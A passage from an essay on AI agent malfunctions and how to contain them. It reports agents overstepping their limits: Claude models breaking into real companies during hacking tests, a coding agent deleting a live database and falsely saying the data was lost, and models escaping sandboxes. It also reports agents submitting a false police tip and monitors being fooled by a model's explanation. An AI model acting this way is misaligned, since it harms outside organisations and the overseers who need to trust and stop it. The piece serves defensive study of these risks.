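The gun and robot incidents involved no wrong advice like this. A malfunctioning gun can't mislead its crew about cutting the power, but a user who believed this agent would have given up on data that was still recoverable. The advice doesn't show that the agent was trying to keep the data lost, since language models often produce confident false statements. The agent's later explanation that it had "panicked" is also poor evidence of why it acted.

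A few days later Vanlightly came across another case, in which Google's coding agent Gemini CLI deleted Anurag Gupta's files while he was only trying it out. An agent being tried out on real files has the same access to them as one in regular use.

### Hacking exercises with an open connection

The makers of Replit's agent could have looked up what it had access to, but nobody knew that the models in Anthropic's hacking exercises could reach the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes these "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into another machine on a made-up network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic uses them to measure a model's hacking skills before release, so it leaves off the safeguards its public models have. The prompts set no limits on where to search, and the internet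 connection was supposed to be closed but was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

The three break-ins that Anthropic found first ended in different ways:

| Model | What it did | What ended it | Known loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target | Nothing that Anthropic mentions | The model took credentials, downloaded user data and deleted records |
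| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software repository | The repository's security systems removed the package after about an hour | 15 systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's systems |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company | The model stopped after concluding that the company was real | Unauthorised access to that company's systems |

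Opus 4.7 and the research model started looking elsewhere only after they had trouble reaching their fictional targets. In a fourth incident, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it had been unable to abort its task. The model had apparently tried to stop, but the exercise included no way to do so. If that is right, a working exit might have ended the malfunction before it did any harm.

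Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to Anthropic, so a supervisor would have had much more time to step in than people had at Lohatla or in the Patriot control station. But nobody seems to have been watching. Anthropic lists real-time monitoring among the measures that would have revealed the problem sooner.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a similar challenge with internet access deliberately enabled, as was its standard practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. AISI no longer allows such access as standard.

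OpenAI's models were working in an isolated test environment when they exploited a previously unknown flaw to get out. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models, as Fortune (2026) reported.

### Working around a restriction

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four groups of milder cases from the company's tests and its staff's everyday use of Claude. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on the tool it uses to fetch web pages. Anthropic left out the organisations' names and some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It judged the real-world impact minimal.

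In the best-known case, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. It wrote that it recalled someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page gave no description, and submitted the tip anonymously. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

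A website marked a false tip from Anthropic's Claude as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Without the spam filter, detectives might have spent days investigating it. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone. If so, the danger came almost entirely from layout. The same sentences would have been harmless in a dummy form. The random choice of page meant they could affect a murder inquiry, much as the direction a runaway gun points determines which crews are in danger.

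In the other cases, the model treated a barrier as a problem to solve. When Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a university tool that it needed for a scientific analysis, it got into the university's server and ran commands there. During a researcher's statistics project, Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. Anthropic calls this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it cannot complete a task as given.

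### How the incidents came to light

Anthropic began reviewing its hacking exercises on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and found all three of its own incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for up to three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything either.

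The first search missed the January incident, which staff found in August while collecting transcripts for METR, an independent evaluation group. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude read the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. It may still have missed some. When Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's insistence that it was in a simulation.

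First accounts of incidents have tended to understate what happened. In July Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.7 had gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Its September assessment added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The same day, outside investigators reported that the rogue activity of OpenAI's agents was more extensive than previously disclosed and involved more than ten undisclosed websites, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout*. Google's Gemini got into three real companies' websites during a test in May. Google disclosed this only after The Wall Street Journal approached it, according to Bot Mutiny. Google says the model stopped each time.

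Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre who now works at the oversight group Transluce, welcomed Anthropic's October disclosure but said it showed the need for credible outside checks. METR's investigation of the four incidents, with access to transcripts and Anthropic's employees, is one such check.

Companies may hold back their worst cases, but harmless agent malfunctions are even less likely to become public, as is also true of guns and outages. Suppose agents malfunction 1,000 times and do real harm in 20 cases. If half of the harmful cases become public but only 1% of the harmless ones do, the public record will contain about ten of each. A reader would think that half of all malfunctions do harm, when the true share is 2%. Published cases are therefore a poor guide to how severe a typical malfunction is, though they can still show how a severe one unfolds.

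Most of the serious incidents happened in exercises where people had asked a model to attack something without the usual safeguards in place. Anthropic thinks the same behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. The October cases are partial evidence against this view, since some came from ordinary internal work, but they were far milder.

### Whether the agent's aim changes the harm

When the link on gun 124 broke, the barrel swung and the shells went wherever it pointed. If the crews had been standing somewhere else, nothing in the gun would have gone looking for them. Anthropic's research model did go looking. Suppose that any one target has a probability *q* of having a weakness that the agent can use. An agent that examines *n* targets then finds at least one opening with probability

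1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

The research model scanned about 9,000 targets:

| Chance that one target has a usable weakness | One target | 100 targets | 9,000 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 10% | More than 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 59% |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The values of *q* are invented, and real weaknesses are not independent. But the calculation shows why a barrier that would stop nearly every accidental movement may not stop an agent that keeps trying. A broken machine hits a barrier once, or a few times in the same place. In the last row, repeated attempts make no difference because there is no way in.

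Anthropic's experiments with Opus 4.7 come closer to testing the strong version of the claim, that a system's intent makes no difference to the harm. Anthropic also re-ran this model with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The model went ahead significantly less often, and layout cannot explain the difference because the model's access, target and earlier steps stayed the same.

The experiment measures how often an attack happens and not how much harm it does, but with these agents the two are hard to separate. The victims had not noticed the break-ins and nobody was watching the runs, so for the research model, the time to correction depended entirely on when the model stopped itself. If it had carried on, as it did in most of Anthropic's re-runs, the same break-in would probably have done more damage. A model's behavior after the first harmful step helps determine how severe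 the incident is, just as a robot's reaction after contact determines how badly it injures someone it has trapped.

Chance also plays a large part. In AISI's test, the model, the challenge and the connection were apparently the same in all 43 runs, yet 34 stayed within scope, so neither layout nor a fixed intent explains why only some runs went wrong. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and six of them, about one in 23,500, led to a break-in. The two rates are not comparable, since Anthropic's runs covered many models and exercises. Still, they suggest that an open connection is rarely enough by itself, and that the model and the task matter a great deal.

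"Intent" here means pursuing an assigned task. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals of their own or tried to evade oversight. By the definition that Ward and colleagues proposed, the Opus 4.7 and research-model break-ins were probably still intended. The models turned to outside systems when they could not reach their targets, so if somebody had guaranteed them the hidden data, they would have had no reason to break in. The harm to the security company was a side-effect of Mythos 5's plan. The model had no information about the company, whose scanner installed the package during its routine checks of new packages. That harm depended on layout, as the damage to Alice's car did, but the package was there only because the model was trying to finish its task.

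### Whether reach still caps the loss

Defenders of the strong version can accept that persistence makes barriers fail more often and still reply that an agent cannot harm what it cannot reach. McKerchar takes a related position in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, which calls the OpenAI breakout more of a containment story than an attacker story and argues that long-established security basics still decide the outcome. Sophos has an interest in that conclusion, but the Replit case supports it. The agent ignored its instructions and gave false advice, yet the damage was limited to one company's database, which a rollback restored.

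The reply is true by definition, because whatever an agent harms must have been within its reach. Testing it requires drawing the boundary beforehand and then checking whether the damage crosses it, just as Leveson and colleagues want to judge coupling before looking at the accidents.

Anthropic's exercises were supposed to run on a closed network, but the models caused damage outside it. They had an internet connection, which they had not opened themselves, so they could reach any organisation online. Knowing this does little to predict the likely loss, however. Each of the three models affected only a handful of the millions of organisations online, partly because it kept to its narrow task. A model with the same connection that was trying to do as much damage as possible would presumably have done far more, so coupling and layout alone cannot explain how much harm was done.

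The boundary of what an agent can reach can also expand during a run, whereas a robot's work envelope stays the same size even after it hits someone. When Mythos 5 obtained the security company's credentials, it gained access to systems that had been closed to it, and each new credential could have led to others. A planner who listed only the accounts the agent held at the start would have missed every system it later harmed.

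The OpenAI incident is an even bigger problem for the reply. The environment was meant to be sealed, and the way out was a flaw that nobody knew existed, so nobody could have listed it in advance. The flaw was part of the layout all along, but because this was recognized only afterwards, it could not have helped anyone predict the loss. A random fault would probably never have exposed the flaw.

Reach does limit the loss if a connection or credential really does not exist, as in the last row of the table. Anthropic's assessment allows a rough comparison of layout with intent. In the simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, newer models took severely harmful actions less than half as often as Mythos 5, but Anthropic believes that cutting the internet connection would have prevented all four real incidents. By this comparison, layout matters more than intent, though both matter. The comparison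 assumes that the isolation would have held, but OpenAI's models got out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated, so the result may change as agents become better at finding ways out.

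## Controlled experiments on how AI agents are connected

Most of the incidents above involved a single agent. When several agents share a task, researchers can keep the model the same and change only how the agents are connected. This directly tests the weak version of the claim, that coupling and layout greatly change the harm a given fault does.

### Independent agents and a central coordinator

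Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. The Google-led group ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of test tasks, including web research, financial analysis and software repair, for 260 combinations. Every arrangement had the same tools, prompts and total reasoning budget.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | "Error amplification" |
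|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, whose answers a program joins without comparing them | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Equals who debate | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Agents under a coordinator that checks their work | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus direct contact between agents | 45.2% | 5.1 |

The large numbers in the last column are estimates, based on the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination problems caused. They are not failure counts. Single agents failed 53.4% of the tasks, so a team that failed every task would fail only 1.9 times as often. Going by the success rates, independent agents failed about 1.2 times as often as a single agent, and coordinated agents failed almost exactly as often. When Kim and colleagues tried to predict success from all their measurements together, error amplification had no significant effect of its own.

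The type of task made a much bigger difference. A coordinated team solved 81% more of the finance tasks than a single agent, because one agent could read company filings while another read the news. On a planning task in Minecraft, coordinated teams did 50% worse than a single agent, and independent teams did 70% worse. A single agent could craft a wall in three steps, whereas a team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see. Teams were also at a disadvantage because they had the same word budget as a single agent and had to use some of it on messages between agents.

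Kim and colleagues then tested three newer models on web research. With GPT-5.2, independent agents did 22% worse than a single agent, but with two versions of Gemini 3 they did 11% and 6% better.

### How an error travels

Suppose one agent researches a question, a second writes a program from the first agent's notes, and a third runs the program and reports the result. The researcher misreads a date. The programmer sees only the notes, where the wrong date looks like any other fact, and the third agent sees only a program that runs without errors. Both do their jobs correctly with what they receive, but neither sees the original page, which would have revealed the mistake.

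*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces 95 failed runs back to their first error and finds that the first visible symptom appeared a median of five recorded steps later. Typically, one agent formed a false belief and sent it to another, which acted on it. In one of the systems, 90% of the failed runs contained evidence against the error, but the agents never used it.

Agreement can make an error harder to remove. According to *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), agents that had agreed too early in a debate were 1.62 times as likely as usual to ignore a later correction, though they ignored it in only about one case in six.

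A small calculation shows how checking affects a chain of agents. Suppose each agent introduces an error with probability *p*, and nobody downstream fixes it unless a checkpoint catches it. If each error has a probability *d* of being caught, the final result of a chain of *n* agents contains an error with probability

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *d*))ⁿ

The table uses an invented error rate of 5% and a checkpoint after each agent that catches 80% of errors. In the last column, each checkpoint is skipped half the time because someone assumes another agent has done the check.

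| Agents in the chain | No checkpoints | Checkpoint after each agent | Half the checks skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 3% | 9% |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 26% |
| 30 | 79% | 26% | 60% |

A single check at the end that caught 80% of errors would give the same figures as the middle column. But the agents in between would already have acted on the errors, which matters if they were sending emails or deleting files and not just drafting text.

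Real chains can do better than this. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) reports that in three-agent chains that included newer models such as GPT-5.3, the score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Each agent refined the previous answer, so it worked partly as a checkpoint.

The table assumes that a checker's mistakes are independent of the original one, so checkpoints can also do worse than it suggests. In *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026), average accuracy on a question-answering test fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points when a planted error reached one agent, and by 16 to 27 points when it reached all of them through the shared task description. These ranges cover six ways of connecting the agents. A checker that has read the same false statement has no reason to object to it. Similarly, the Patriot units that shared a false track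 only made one another more confident.

### One faulty agent in a chain, a group or a hierarchy

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, introduced faults deliberately, which tests severity better than waiting for errors to occur. They made one agent faulty in each of six existing team designs, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting mistakes into its messages. The tasks were coding, maths, translation and judging texts.

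Performance fell by 23.7% in chains, where work passes in one direction, 10.5% in flat groups, where agents all talk to one another, and 5.5% in hierarchies. The paper's conclusion gives larger drops for hierarchies, of 12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault. Huang and colleagues think hierarchies did best because the agent at the top saw several versions of the same answer and could compare them. The designs differed in their prompts and number of agents, so team structure may not explain the whole difference.

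In a three-agent coding chain, a faulty agent cut the score from 76.2 to 43.3. Huang and colleagues brought it back to 75.0 by telling every agent that it could challenge the others' work and by adding an inspector that read and corrected each message. The agents were also easy to fool. In one test, teams of all six designs accepted faulty code that included a comment saying the bug had been fixed.

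*When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) seems to contradict the ranking. When messages between agents were lost or damaged, flat teams still completed 53.0% of their tasks, while hierarchies completed 3.2% and chains 3.3%. The hierarchies in this experiment had only one path for evidence to reach the final agent, so a single lost message cut it off. The flat teams had a second, direct path, and the top agent in Huang's hierarchies also had more than one because it received several answers. The name of the arrangement therefore matters less than whether the deciding agent gets information by more than one path.

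Dividing a task among agents does not provide that second route. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) points out that agents working on different parts of a task are not backups for one another, so the whole result depends on every part. More than half of the flat teams' remaining failures were silent, compared with fewer than a fifth in the other two arrangements. A silent failure can last much longer because nobody knows to correct it.

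Huang's ranking was the same with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, but both models are now old. The evidence from newer models is mixed. The chains in *Hallucination Cascade* reduced errors, and independent agents did well with Gemini 3 but badly with GPT-5.2. How the agents are connected still matters with newer models, and a test of software teams in November 2026 shows this even more clearly.

### When everyone assumes someone else has checked

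*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single Claude model with a team of nine copies of it, one manager and eight programmers, on the same job. It followed up *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which found that teams met business goals better than single agents but behaved less ethically.

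In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to decide which one to sacrifice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and treating 27 of them at $4,000 each while discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each costs an average of $1,445.

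The team built with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the test, detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the same model working alone, missing about 16 more of the 28 sick patients. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others had gaps of 12 to 17. How a model behaves alone is a poor guide to how it behaves in a team, and a stronger model does not reliably help.

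Srinivasan and colleagues blame much of the gap on *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for somebody else. The manager split the job into eight parts, and each programmer worked on one. Often nobody ran the finished program on real data, because that was not part of anyone's assignment. Agents that noticed the program was missing sick patients sometimes ignored the problem, explained it away or left it to a colleague. Staying within an assignment is usually good behaviour in an agent, as the break-ins in the previous section show, but here it meant that nobody was responsible for the overall result.

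They tried several changes to the team. The table gives the gain in safety score over the unchanged team, averaged across the five models.

| Change | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat for all agents | 12.5 points (could be chance) | 4.3 points |
| Written safety specification from the manager | 15.2 points | 5.3 points |
| One programmer named as safety lead | 26.4 points | 1.5 points (could be chance) |
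| Safety lead and specification together | 31.8 points | 8.5 points |
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 points | 12.4 points |

On the sepsis task, giving the safety lead authority to change any part of the program was enough to match a single agent. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Telling all eight programmers that they were each responsible for safety also did not reliably help, as one would expect if the problem is that each relies on the others.

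Three behaviours (testing the whole program, noticing harm, and trying to fix it) statistically accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the recommender. Diffusion of responsibility may therefore be the main cause of the gap on the sepsis task and a minor cause on the recommender. Even the 84% is uncertain as an estimate of cause, because Srinivasan and colleagues assigned the arrangements at random but could only observe the behaviours.

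### One agent for everyone, or one each

In Srinivasan's teams, all the agents had the same goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each served a different person and had to share something, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order. It compared these agents with one coordinator that served everybody, using up to five models in 77 scenarios.

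A coordinator usually did better than separate agents. When researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs, a Claude Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for separate agents that could message one another and 7% for separate agents that could not. Agents in larger groups were also less likely to act. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents took any action in groups of four, but 10% did in groups of sixteen.

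Adding a leader with no jobs of its own improved the results at every group size. When its instructions also told it to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight did even better than the coordinator. This looks like the same effect as the safety lead's, since the leader now had the task of setting priorities.

Adding a leader did not help with group orders, where the problem was timing. In each scenario, one person made a specific request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. Somebody sent the request to the agent placing the order in at least 94% of cases, but that agent had it in view when ordering in only 47% to 67%. The ordering step was too tightly coupled to leave time for the message to arrive. Paliskara and colleagues then blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, which is an interlock in the sense used here. In reruns of cases that Opus 5 agents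 had failed, the agents honoured the request 73% of the time with the block, 47% with a leader in charge of ordering, and 46% with no change.

More communication did not always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents that could message each other booked urgent patients successfully 70% of the time, compared with 81% for agents that shared only the patient notes and the calendar. In most failures with scattered information, some agent already had all the facts it needed but did not act on them. New instructions, such as to book before ending the call, raised the messaging agents' success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%, with no change to the connections. The arrangement alone therefore did not determine the outcome.

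The models also behaved differently from one another in the same arrangement. OpenAI's and Alibaba's models stopped or shrank other people's computing jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Sonnet 5 did so 0.59 times and Opus 5 never did. This is evidence against the strong version of the claim, although the groups whose agents interfered usually got more valuable work done.

### What the scores leave out

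These experiments support the weak version of the claim, but they measure harm poorly. Only the ones with planted errors or damaged messages hold the fault constant. In the others, the arrangement affects both how often faults occur and how bad the results are, and a single score combines the two. A wrong quiz answer loses one point, regardless of how someone might have used it. The sepsis score comes closer to measuring real harm, but a program that treated every patient would get a perfect safety score.

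Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and both November's software-team study and *Worse Together* came from Anthropic's fellowship programme. Paliskara and colleagues used AI judges to decide whether an agent had interfered without consent, and did not check their decisions against human judgements. All the patients, budgets and orders were simulated.

The most important gap for containment is that Huang's hierarchies never had a faulty coordinator, only faulty subordinates. In a flat team and a chain, Huang and colleagues did corrupt the agent that handed out the work, and coding scores fell to 25.3 and 22.0, compared with 29.3 and 26.8 when they corrupted the agent that did the work. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a coordinator can keep an error local by comparing its workers' results with independent evidence, but it can also send one false premise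 to all of them or lose a correct finding by summarizing it badly.

A malfunctioning coordinator can also harm more people than any one of the agents it replaces. Suppose eight people each have an agent that seriously malfunctions 2% of the time and harms only its own user, and that a shared coordinator would seriously malfunction 1% of the time but harm all eight. The coordinator halves the expected number of people harmed, from 0.16 to 0.08. But it creates a 1% chance that all eight are harmed at once, which would almost never happen with agents that fail independently.

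## Which containment measures the evidence supports for AI

Before any agent starts work, an organisation chooses between one coordinator and eight separate agents. It also decides what an agent can access, how fast it can act and who can stop it. The following example uses invented numbers to compare some of these decisions. An agent assigned to tidy a customer database misreads its instructions and starts deleting live records at 20 a second. A person notices and stops it after ten minutes, when it has deleted 20 × 600 = 12,000 records.

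| Arrangement | Live records deleted | Records lost for good |
|---|---|---|
| No containment | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Last night's backup, which the agent cannot touch | 12,000 | Only what changed since last night |
| Cap of one deletion a second | 600 | 600 |
| Automatic cut-off at 100 deletions in a minute | 100 | 100 |
| Pause for approval after 50 deletions, and a person refuses | 50 | 50 |
| Agent works on a copy | 0 | 0 |

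The fault and the agent's aim are the same in every row. The cap cuts the loss by 95%, and the copy prevents it entirely if someone checks the copy before it replaces the original. These results follow from the assumptions, so the table shows only how each measure is supposed to work.

### What an agent can touch

Security engineers' basic rule is *least privilege*, which gives a program only the access its task requires. An agent that corrects addresses needs to read and edit records but not delete them. If its account cannot delete anything, the malfunction in the illustration ends with an error message. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies the rule to the current task rather than the agent as a whole, so access changes with the task and any increase needs explicit permission.

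Narrow permissions limit what an agent can reach, and permissions that expire also limit how long it can act. If the agent's credential lasted five minutes, the run would end at 6,000 deletions even if nobody noticed it. NIST, the US standards institute, traces many serious security incidents to tokens that stayed valid for too long, and observes that people who deploy short-lived agents do not always give them short-lived credentials. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partner agencies say systems should check permission at every use, because a system that checks only at start-up can keep acting on outdated permission. The Amazon outage began with a similar mistake, when a slow program acted on a check it had made much earlier.

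The evidence for narrow permissions comes mostly from cases where they were missing. Cloudflare's job could delete every customer's prefixes, and Mythos 5 picked up credentials that gave access to a security company's systems. When permissions block a deletion, the incident rarely becomes public, as with other harmless malfunctions.

Least privilege often fails because people grant too much access to save themselves trouble. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) proposes giving an agent a small baseline of access and letting it borrow more within limits set by its owner. Borrowing carries a penalty that rises with the power of the access and is infinite for combinations the agent must never hold. Borrowed access expires when its lease ends, and repeated requests prompt the owner to reconsider the baseline. The agent can see the penalties, so it can choose the plan that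 needs the least access. The design is speculative, and the part that relies on the agent's choices would help little if those choices were the problem, though the owner's limits would still apply.

Permissions can also be too narrow. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes agents whose access was so limited that they worked from partial information. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had a worse combination of little information and full ability to act. It seems safer to restrict what an agent can change before restricting what it can see, except where the information itself is sensitive.

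Separating test systems from live ones further limits what an agent can affect, because it has no route to the live systems. Engineers usually do this with a *sandbox*, an environment in which a program can access only the files and connections they choose to expose. Replit promised to separate its development and live databases after its agent deleted the live one. Having the agent work on a copy also makes its changes easier to check. A reviewer can look at the overall result, such as a database with 12,000 fewer customers, and decide whether to accept it without judging each deletion.

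A sandbox offers no protection if people are wrong about its boundaries, as they were in Anthropic's hacking exercises. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) states that sandboxing works only if every relevant effect passes through the sandbox. Operators should therefore test a boundary from the inside before each run rather than rely on a diagram or a sentence in the agent's instructions. According to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026), many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of sandbox escapes may have occurred in the summer of 2026. That is a guess, but a plausible one given how late the known cases came to light.

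A backup outside the agent's reach makes a data loss temporary instead of permanent, though it doesn't stop or slow the malfunction. Lemkin got his data back from Replit through a rollback. In an incident that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* analyses, one account could delete both a database and its backups, so the owners lost both. A warning in the agent's prompt would not have changed what that account could do. The credentials needed for recovery also have to be out of the agent's reach, or the restore procedure may fail in a real emergency even if it worked in a drill.

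Even a perfect backup takes time to restore, as the ten-day recovery from the CrowdStrike outage suggests. Backups also don't protect against disclosure. A backup could have restored the records that Claude Opus 4.7 deleted from a real company, but it could not have undone the model's earlier download of user data.

### How fast and how widely it can act

A cap on the rate of actions lowers *r* in the earlier bound on harm, which gives people more time to intervene. Cloudflare's job happened to run slowly enough for people to intervene, whereas a rate cap slows a system by design.

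How much a cap reduces the loss depends on how people discover the problem. The illustration assumes that someone notices after ten minutes, whatever the damage. If instead nobody notices until 1,000 records are missing, and stopping the agent then takes two minutes, the loss is 1,000 + 20 × 120 = 3,400 records without a cap and 1,000 + 120 = 1,120 with a cap of one record a second. The cap then cuts the loss by two-thirds rather than 95%, because slower damage takes longer to attract attention.

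A cap on the total number of actions does not have this weakness, since it ends the run after a fixed amount of harm whether or not anyone is looking. *Bounded Agents* (2026) develops the idea for agents that delegate work to other agents. Every resource gets a score from 0 to 1 for the damage its misuse could do, and every agent gets a ceiling. The resources agent *i* can use are

{*r* in scope(*i*) : blast(*r*) ≤ *β*(max) − *β*(used)}

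where blast(*r*) is the resource's score and *β*(used) is how much of the ceiling earlier actions have consumed. An agent with a ceiling of 0.5 that has used 0.4 could still edit a draft scored at 0.05 but could not open a customer database scored at 0.3. The system updates the total before each action. An agent can pass on no more scope or budget than it has, so reach can only shrink down the chain, and a compromised agent near the bottom can do only limited damage.

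The proof is sound but depends on scores that people assign in advance. Nobody preparing the Mythos 5 exercise would have scored the security company whose scanner installed the model's package. The rule also constrains the coordinator at the top of the chain least, although the coordinator has the widest scope.

Staged release limits how many copies of a fault are active at once. For agents, the release may be a new model, new instructions or wider permissions. The CrowdStrike outage shows the harm that can follow when one kind of file skips the stages. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends giving agents access and independence in steps, and taking them back after failures. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* proposes widening authority separately for each kind of action, because a good record at editing text is no evidence that an agent can safely delete databases.

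A small first stage catches common faults but misses rare ones. If a fault appears once in 23,500 runs, as the break-ins did in Anthropic's exercises, a trial of 1,000 runs has about a 4% chance of showing it even once. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 70,000 runs. Staging also works only if the agent behaves in the trial as it will later, which is doubtful for models that change their behaviour when they detect a test.

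### How a malfunction ends

An automatic cut-off stops an agent when a measurement crosses a threshold, which shortens the time to correction to seconds. The end-stops that Young wanted on the Lohatla gun would have been one such cut-off, and the spam filter that caught Claude's false murder tip was a simpler one.

A count of deletions does not depend on the agent's explanation of them, unlike the judgment of the monitors that accepted Mythos 5's explanations. But simple thresholds cause false alarms, as in the Amazon outage. The limit that Amazon planned for its health check would in effect cap the cut-off itself.

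Human approval comes before the harm, so it reduces the time to correction for that action to zero. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says a person should approve actions where mistakes would have serious consequences, such as system resets, outgoing network traffic and the deletion of critical records. It says the designers or operators should decide which actions those are, not the agent. The Replit agent could act on the live database without human approval.

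The usual objection to requiring human approval is that reviewers start approving requests out of habit. Suppose an agent asks 400 times a day and one request in 8,000 is harmful. A reviewer who approves everything will make one mistake in 20 working days, and will learn that reading the requests is a waste of time. If the agent has to ask only before deleting or sending something, perhaps four times a day, the same harmful request is one in 80 and the reviewer has time to read it. Hawley's work on Patriot crews suggests that asking less often doesn't remove the problem, but the lower volume is still a reason to ask rarely.

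Making the step reversible is better still, where possible. A database can mark records as deleted and erase them a month later, so that only the erasure needs approval. For steps that remain irreversible, the gate has to be able to block the action. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* contrasts such gates with advisory reviews, which can record a rejection while the action goes ahead. Approval to prepare must also not count as approval to act, as it did with the Patriot batteries' standby launchers.

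The last of the eight measures is a stop that works without the agent's cooperation. The freeze that Lemkin's agent ignored was only an instruction, and an agent can ignore a message telling it to stop in the same way. An effective stop ends the program that carries out the model's commands, cancels the agent's credentials and closes its network connection. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends mechanisms to interrupt or halt agents, alongside live monitoring.

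The stop should also hold if the agent is never notified of it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* gives the example of a worker program that has lost its authority but has not been notified, so it keeps working correctly according to the information it has. The remedy is to number each grant of authority and have the database reject any change that carries an old number. This resembles lockout in a factory, where the lock holds regardless of the machine's control signals or what a colleague believes about the state of the repair.

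Stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. For example, ending the run would not have taken down the package that Mythos 5 published. Stopping an agent halfway through a change can also leave a system in a worse state than finishing the change or never starting it.

US guidance from October 2026 calls for company leaders to take part personally in decisions to pause or restart a project, according to CyberScoop. This seems right for restarts, because there is time to think and the danger has to be understood first, but requiring it for a pause could delay the correction. An AI company could sensibly let any engineer halt a run, as an aircraft carrier lets any sailor call off a landing, and have its leaders decide when the run resumes.

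### What is advice and what is law

Almost all the guidance on containing agents is voluntary. On 1 May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) released joint guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre that covers nearly every measure above. It advises organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, to use them only for low-risk tasks and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. It also notes that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so many organisations evidently already use them for more than low-risk tasks.

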